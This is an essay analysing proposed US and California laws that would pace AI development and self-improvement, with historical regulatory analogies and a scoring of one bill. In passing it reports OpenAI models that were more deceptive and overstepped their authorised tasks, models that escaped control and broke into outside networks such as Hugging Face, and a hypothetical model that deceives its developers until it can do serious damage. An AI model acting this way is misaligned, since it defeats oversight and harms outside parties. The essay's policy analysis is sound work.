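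A California bill would cap the share of compute that a company can devote to recursive self-improvement and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. The governor's emergency services office would review and adjust both limits every quarter, according to the San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them.

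Each company would also publish a monthly report on how much compute it used for safety and how much for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify it. The evaluators would therefore have to distinguish safety work from capabilities work, which Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid asking of their auditors. Becker's side has not yet worked out what the evaluators would cost.

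It is unclear whether the limits would apply from the start. The San Francisco Focal's first article describes a cap and a wait that companies "would" face. Its article the next day, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes limits that the emergency services office could impose only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The office could then restrict automated AI research, delay the internal use of new models and make companies devote a set share of their compute to reducing risk. By the second account, the bill would at first require only reports, and a company could speed up until somebody made the finding.

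Supporters of the bill worry that companies are using AI to build new AI before anyone understands the risks of existing models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who runs a safety research firm, said this cycle speeds up both the technology and its dangers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a sponsor of the bill, said he was not counting on Congress to pass something similar.

The same day, another state senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced a stricter bill that would pause all development of recursive self-improvement. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package also covers human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. The bills still have to pass the legislature.

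### Limits on development in Congress

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and had a discussion draft ready by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI require a company to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on inputs to development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft sets no single national speed limit, so its effect on the pace of development would depend largely on what bounds CAISI accepted.

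Under the AI safety bill outlined by Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, argued that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). States could set stricter rules of their own.

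Hashim and colleagues object mainly to the timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start around December 2028. Some of that time would be useful for hiring evaluators, who would otherwise have to start testing without established methods.

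Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much more drastic bill on 23 September. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department issued safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). The first part of this definition would be hard to apply because AI already outperforms people at many mental tasks and does worse at others, so officials would have to decide which abilities count.

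Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The same article said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help AI bills in general. An ordinary bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

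Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower ban. His Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit self-improving AI, with criminal penalties for violations, until federal safeguards existed, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require companies to get permission from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced AI model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Schiff had argued in September that researchers were losing control of AI agents and that Congress should not repeat its failure to regulate social media (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

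Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less demanding. It would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. A slow regulator would delay releases under MONITOR, because a model would need approval before going on the market. Under FRONTIER, a company could presumably go ahead unless the regulator stepped in.

In June, Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December proposals (SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER) would override stronger state laws.

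AI companies have drafted rules too. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes tests for severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these tests and audits depend on testing methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

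California already has a mild but binding rule on release. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a report on a model's capabilities before releasing or modifying it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law concerns catastrophic risks, those that could cause more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars of damage. Developers that publish the required documents do not have to wait for anyone's approval.

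### Voluntary review and export controls

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government nevertheless came to control some releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

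Companies now have good reason to treat the voluntary review as compulsory, because officials can pull a model after release. But the government has not explained what a model must do to pass. The administration was still declining to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect turn this informal system into law. That would at least give companies a written procedure.

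The White House has also set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The deadline is based on voluntary commitments that the companies signed with Trump in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

### When companies hold back their own models

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests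 to a weaker model.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

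Both companies gave up sales, so these decisions were more than publicity. But each company set its own standard, ran or chose the tests, and could reverse its decision. Each also risked losing customers to competitors if it waited too long. Neither decision stopped the company from training stronger models.

### The models that nobody has released

Some safety advocates think that rules that apply only at release come too late. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises a Senate bill on testing advanced AI for not requiring companies to disclose anything before they train a system or use it internally. MIRI argues that without such a rule the government can't know what companies are building, and that a superintelligent system would be dangerous even before its developer started using it. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)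 asked the Senate to require independent checks on models before both internal and external deployment.

A rule that began at release would not have prevented the accidents during OpenAI's testing in the summer of 2026. Bonta said that experimental versions of OpenAI's models had escaped the company's control and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and others. According to the San Francisco Focal, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. Bonta sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

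Limits on release could even speed up development. A company that can't sell its best model may have chips to spare, and it can use them to train the next one. It would also lose revenue it needs to buy more chips, so the net effect could go either way. The minimum share of chips for outside customers that Lifland and colleagues suggest avoids this problem, since chips serving customers can't also train models. But it pushes companies to sell as much AI as possible, which makes matters worse if the danger is misuse by customers.

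The SAFE AI Act and California's bill both cover internal use. The drawback is that officials or evaluators would need constant access to the inside of the companies, whereas anyone can notice a public release.

### The case against pacing

According to an article in Lawfare, early rules entrench large companies, because they are best able to comply, and keep newcomers from ever bringing their products to market. Since new ideas build on old ones, less innovation now also means less later. The argument about newcomers is fairly strong against a licensing system like MONITOR's, if a small developer would need the same approval as a large one. It is much weaker against California's bill, which would restrict only five companies and not their smaller rivals.

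Another common objection is that pacing American companies would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and could steal American models and methods, so slowing the American frontier would slow China too. This is true only as far as Chinese companies depend on American ones. If Chinese companies can make progress alone, they would catch up during a long American pause, which is a good reason for Lifland and colleagues to want an international agreement as early as possible.

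## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

People who argue about slowing AI often draw on the same history and reach opposite conclusions. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it, and that the resulting laws protect established firms and soon go out of date. As a recent example of the harm to small firms, he cites Bluesky, a small social media platform that stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required such platforms to verify users' ages. He would rely mostly on general law, such as the right to sue over an injury, which judges can apply to machines that nobody had imagined when the law took shape.

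The 1865 Act was the kind of brittle law Dickinson describes, since Parliament wrote it for fourteen-ton engines and judges had to apply it to a tricycle. But in the early 1930s Britain tried something close to his alternative, relying on broad offences such as dangerous driving, and the 30 mph limit that followed probably saved lives. On American rivers, injured passengers could sue before inspectors began testing boilers, but safety improved sharply when the testing began. Suing works best when the injured person can show who caused the harm and the defendant can pay, and a company could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt it.

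Keith Lindsey's law review note *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) is more sympathetic to regulation. It compares old safety laws with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest AI models assess catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Lindsey presents the red flag laws as regulation that caused unintended harm, but concedes that the note does not prove that Britain lost an industry because of them.

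Lindsey also likens SB 1047 to the steamboat law of 1838, because both left technical details for officials to fill in later. I find this comparison less convincing, since the 1852 law also left details to its inspectors, and that was one of its strengths.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the claim that a country must drop early safeguards to win the AI race. Abiri argues that good rules can help an industry, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Cheaper batteries and government subsidies also helped those firms, so the example shows only that strict standards did not prevent their success.

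Adding more examples cannot settle which lessons carry over to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She found that the comparison can be useful even where they differ, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is true, but it makes the analogy hard to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. A safer method is to work out why an old rule succeeded or failed and then check whether the same cause is present in AI.

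### Limit the harm, or something close to it

The supersonic ban limited speed instead of noise, so designers gained nothing by making aircraft quieter. SB 1047 used computation and cost as rough measures of danger, covering a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and cost more than $100 million.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came out less than four months after the veto, shows how loosely computing power tracks ability. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token, or piece of text, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about

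6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24

Training R1 took 3 percent of the computing power set as SB 1047's threshold. Yet R1 roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, on tests of mathematics and programming.

The money threshold was also going out of date. Lindsey cites a 2024 projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million that year to $31 million by 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below the $100 million threshold after about sixteen months, and a company could then exceed the computing threshold without being covered by the law.

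SB 1047's supporters had a reasonable case for measuring computing power. A company knows how much it will use before training starts, but can't be sure what the model can do until afterwards. R1's test scores don't show that it could have caused a catastrophe, so leaving it out may have done no harm. An early version of the bill targeted the danger more directly by also covering any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause after pressure from industry.

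The lesson carries over, but it applies differently to testing and restricting models. Computing power is a sensible way to choose which models to test first, but a poor basis for deciding which to restrict, because making a large model safer would not exempt it.

### Let someone revise the limit quickly

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the bill's computing threshold starting in 2027, but not its $100 million cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, the agency could have exempted more models by raising the computing threshold, but lowering it would have brought in very few, because most of the additional models would have cost less than $100 million. Parliament made the opposite mistake in 1896, when it let a government board lower the 14 mph speed limit but not raise it.

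Dickinson doubts that agencies can keep up with fast-moving technologies. American rulemaking now requires so many procedures that agencies avoid it and issue informal guidance instead. The FAA's record on supersonic flight supports him, though the NIH's frequent revisions of its recombinant DNA rules show that an agency can keep up.

Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to lobby for a weaker limit. An AI regulator could make this harder by debating and voting in public, as the NIH did, though it would sometimes have to withhold details that would help someone misuse a model.

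### Use the delay to learn

Some supporters of pacing already describe it as a way to give research more time. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes a proposal by three state legislators from California, New York and Illinois. They want the leading companies to agree to pace development, with independent verification, until safety research catches up.

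That is a good reason to wait, but it isn't an exit condition, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the research had caught up. A usable condition would include a test, such as whether outside evaluators can find faults that a company has deliberately planted in a model. If the evaluators keep missing the faults, the pause has not yet produced the tools they need.

Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase risk, because developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner. Similarly, drivers might go faster if they had better brakes. A pacing rule therefore has to make companies use what they learn during the delay to reduce risk, not just to move faster afterwards.

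Researchers can learn some things only by building or using more capable models, so containment is better than a complete stop, as it was for recombinant DNA. For example, researchers could study a new model on isolated computers before its developer uses it to help train another.

### Count displaced harm

A driverless car replaces a human driver, so Waymo can compare its cars' crashes with human drivers'. But an AI model might replace a doctor's guess, a search engine or nothing at all, so nobody can calculate one figure for the harm caused by what AI in general replaces.

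The calculation is still possible for particular uses, and the result often differs between capability pacing and deployment pacing. Suppose a hospital system would prevent 300 deaths a year with an existing model and 340 with its successor. Banning the use of both models for a year would result in 340 more deaths, while delaying only the successor for a year would result in 40 more, because the hospitals could keep using the existing model.

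The loss from a pause is larger if the next model can do something useful that current models can't do at all, such as find a cure for a disease. Supporters of a pause should count that possible loss, and opponents should not count the benefits of models that people can already use.

### Dangers that leave no second chance

Many of the successful rules, such as the steamboat law of 1852 and the 30 mph limit, came after a long series of deaths. If an AI system permanently disempowered humanity, people could not write a better law afterwards.

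However, large accidents often follow smaller ones, and people can learn from the smaller ones. OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during testing last summer without causing a catastrophe.

This reply works only if the small accidents have the same causes as the large ones. A careless model will probably make many small mistakes, but a model that is deliberately deceiving its developers might make none until it can do serious damage. So for this kind of danger, a good safety record is weaker evidence than it is for cars.

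Recombinant DNA is the closest precedent for AI in this respect, because biologists also feared harm they could not reverse and acted before any accident had happened. The possibility of an irreversible disaster is a strong reason to restrict AI earlier than Parliament restricted cars, but it does not justify a delay that does nothing to reduce the danger.

### Faster and harder to see

AI also changes much faster than cars did. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A limit based on this year's best model may be out of date next year, whereas the 20 mph limit took several years to seem far too low.

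Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to, as California did with Cruise and the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. But in both cases, people were already using the product. Officials would have been slower to act on a model they did not know existed.

People outside an AI company can't easily see what its newest model is doing, whereas police could see early cars and whole cities could hear supersonic jets. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. Keep the Future Human, which argues for strict limits on advanced AI, points out that computing power is much easier to control than software.

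Chips are easy to count, but counting them doesn't show what they are running. In 1871, Congress required steamboats to carry a tamper-proof pressure recorder. A useful equivalent for AI would be a record of training runs that a company's staff and models cannot alter. This record would be much harder to build than a pressure gauge, and companies would have good reason to worry about spies reading it.

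### Rival states

When Britain limited the speed of its early cars, French makers gained customers, but their lead did not endanger anyone in Britain. A foreign AI system could do harm across borders, so a country that slows its own AI companies might lose its lead without becoming safer.

Abiri replies that such leads are too brief to justify giving up safeguards. He has good evidence of how quickly rivals catch up, at least by the measure he uses. But a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the leading country used it to automate AI research and pull further ahead. His argument is therefore stronger for safety checks that take weeks than for a year-long pause.

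An agreement between countries would help with this, but its terms could lead some countries to reject it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in it. China would probably raise the same objection to an AI agreement that froze the current ranking of countries.

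Countries would also need to check one another's compliance. Keep the Future Human argues for hard, unambiguous caps on computing power, because each country could then verify that its rivals were not exceeding them. Such caps conflict with the lesson about limiting the harm itself, because they treat safe and dangerous models alike. A treaty may have to use a cruder measure than a national regulator would, because rivals must be able to trust it.

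### Famous cases

Dickinson's history includes novels, comic books, films and video games, which critics accused of corrupting people, while Lindsey's includes exploding boilers and contaminated food. These choices help explain why the first collection suggests overreaction and the second suggests weak regulation. Hatz included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations, so her method also favours works that find the nuclear comparison useful.

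We can't tell from these collections how often early rules succeed, but a single case can show how a rule fails. For example, an AI rule with the same fault as the supersonic ban would give developers no reason to build a safer model.

### Scoring California's bill

Senator Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act is a good test of these lessons because it would limit development directly. The scores below, from 0 to 2, are my judgement of the bill based on descriptions by its supporters and the press.

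| Lesson | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the harm or a close measure of it | 1 | The cap targets self-improvement, but it measures computing power and not danger |
| Let someone revise the limit quickly | 2 | The state's emergency services office could adjust both limits every quarter |
| Use the delay to learn | 1 | Companies would report how much computing power goes to safety, but not necessarily what they learned |
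| Count displaced harm | 1 | The limits target internal use and not sales, but supporters have given no estimate of what slower progress would cost |

Suppose the bill caps self-improvement at 10 percent of a company's computing power. Over a year, the company doubles its chips, and better software doubles what each chip can do. The same 10 percent would then do four times as much research. To hold the amount of research steady, the office would have to lower the cap to 2.5 percent by the end of the year, which means cutting it by about 29 percent each quarter.

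Quarterly review is frequent enough for such changes. In September, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 3.5 per quarter. The NIH took eighteen months to relax its rules after the Falmouth workshop. At the current rate, the best score on the AI index would rise about 21 points in that time.

However, the average hides sudden jumps, because each new model can raise the record on the day it appears. The index is also based on models that outsiders can test, while the bill concerns models inside companies. The office would therefore need to act between reviews if a company's new model was much more capable than expected.

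It might also have to wait for a finding of danger before setting any limits, and The San Francisco Focal reports that the process could include working with companies on alternatives. If that took six months, the index would rise about 7 points before the first limit applied.

Requiring companies to reserve computing power for reducing risk would address the third lesson better than reports alone, but a company could still use that computing power on research that achieved nothing.

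### What would show that the delay reduced risk?

The office would need evidence that companies were safer when they reached a given level of capability than they would have been without the limits. Slower progress alone would not be enough, because the same danger might arrive later.

Incidents in which companies lose control of their models could provide some of that evidence. The San Francisco Focal reported 79 further incidents at OpenAI, enough that changes in the rate may be measurable, although a single fault could cause many of the incidents.

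Suppose the five companies covered by the bill report 80 incidents in the six months before the limits begin and 40 in the next six. The drop may only reflect less automated research. If the companies did half as much, the rate of incidents per unit of research has not changed. If they did 80 percent as much, the rate has fallen by 37.5 percent, which would be more encouraging. The monthly reports could supply the data for this comparison if they showed how much computing power went to automated research.

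The office would also have to check whether companies' ability to detect incidents had changed. Better monitoring could raise the number of reported incidents even as the actual number fell, much as compulsory insurance may have raised the number of recorded road accidents in 1931.

A stronger test would vary the length of the wait. The office could randomly assign some new models a one-month wait and others a three-month wait, and have the same evaluators examine them all. If evaluators found more serious faults during the longer wait, and developers fixed them before using the models to train others, the extra time would have done some good. With only five companies, it might take years to collect enough cases. The office also should not give a short wait to a model that already looks dangerous.

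Finally, the office would have to monitor developers other than the five companies. A smaller developer could buy access to a new model and use it for AI research while the company that made it was still waiting. If dangerous work moved to developers the bill doesn't cover, incidents at the five companies could fall even if the overall risk stayed the same.
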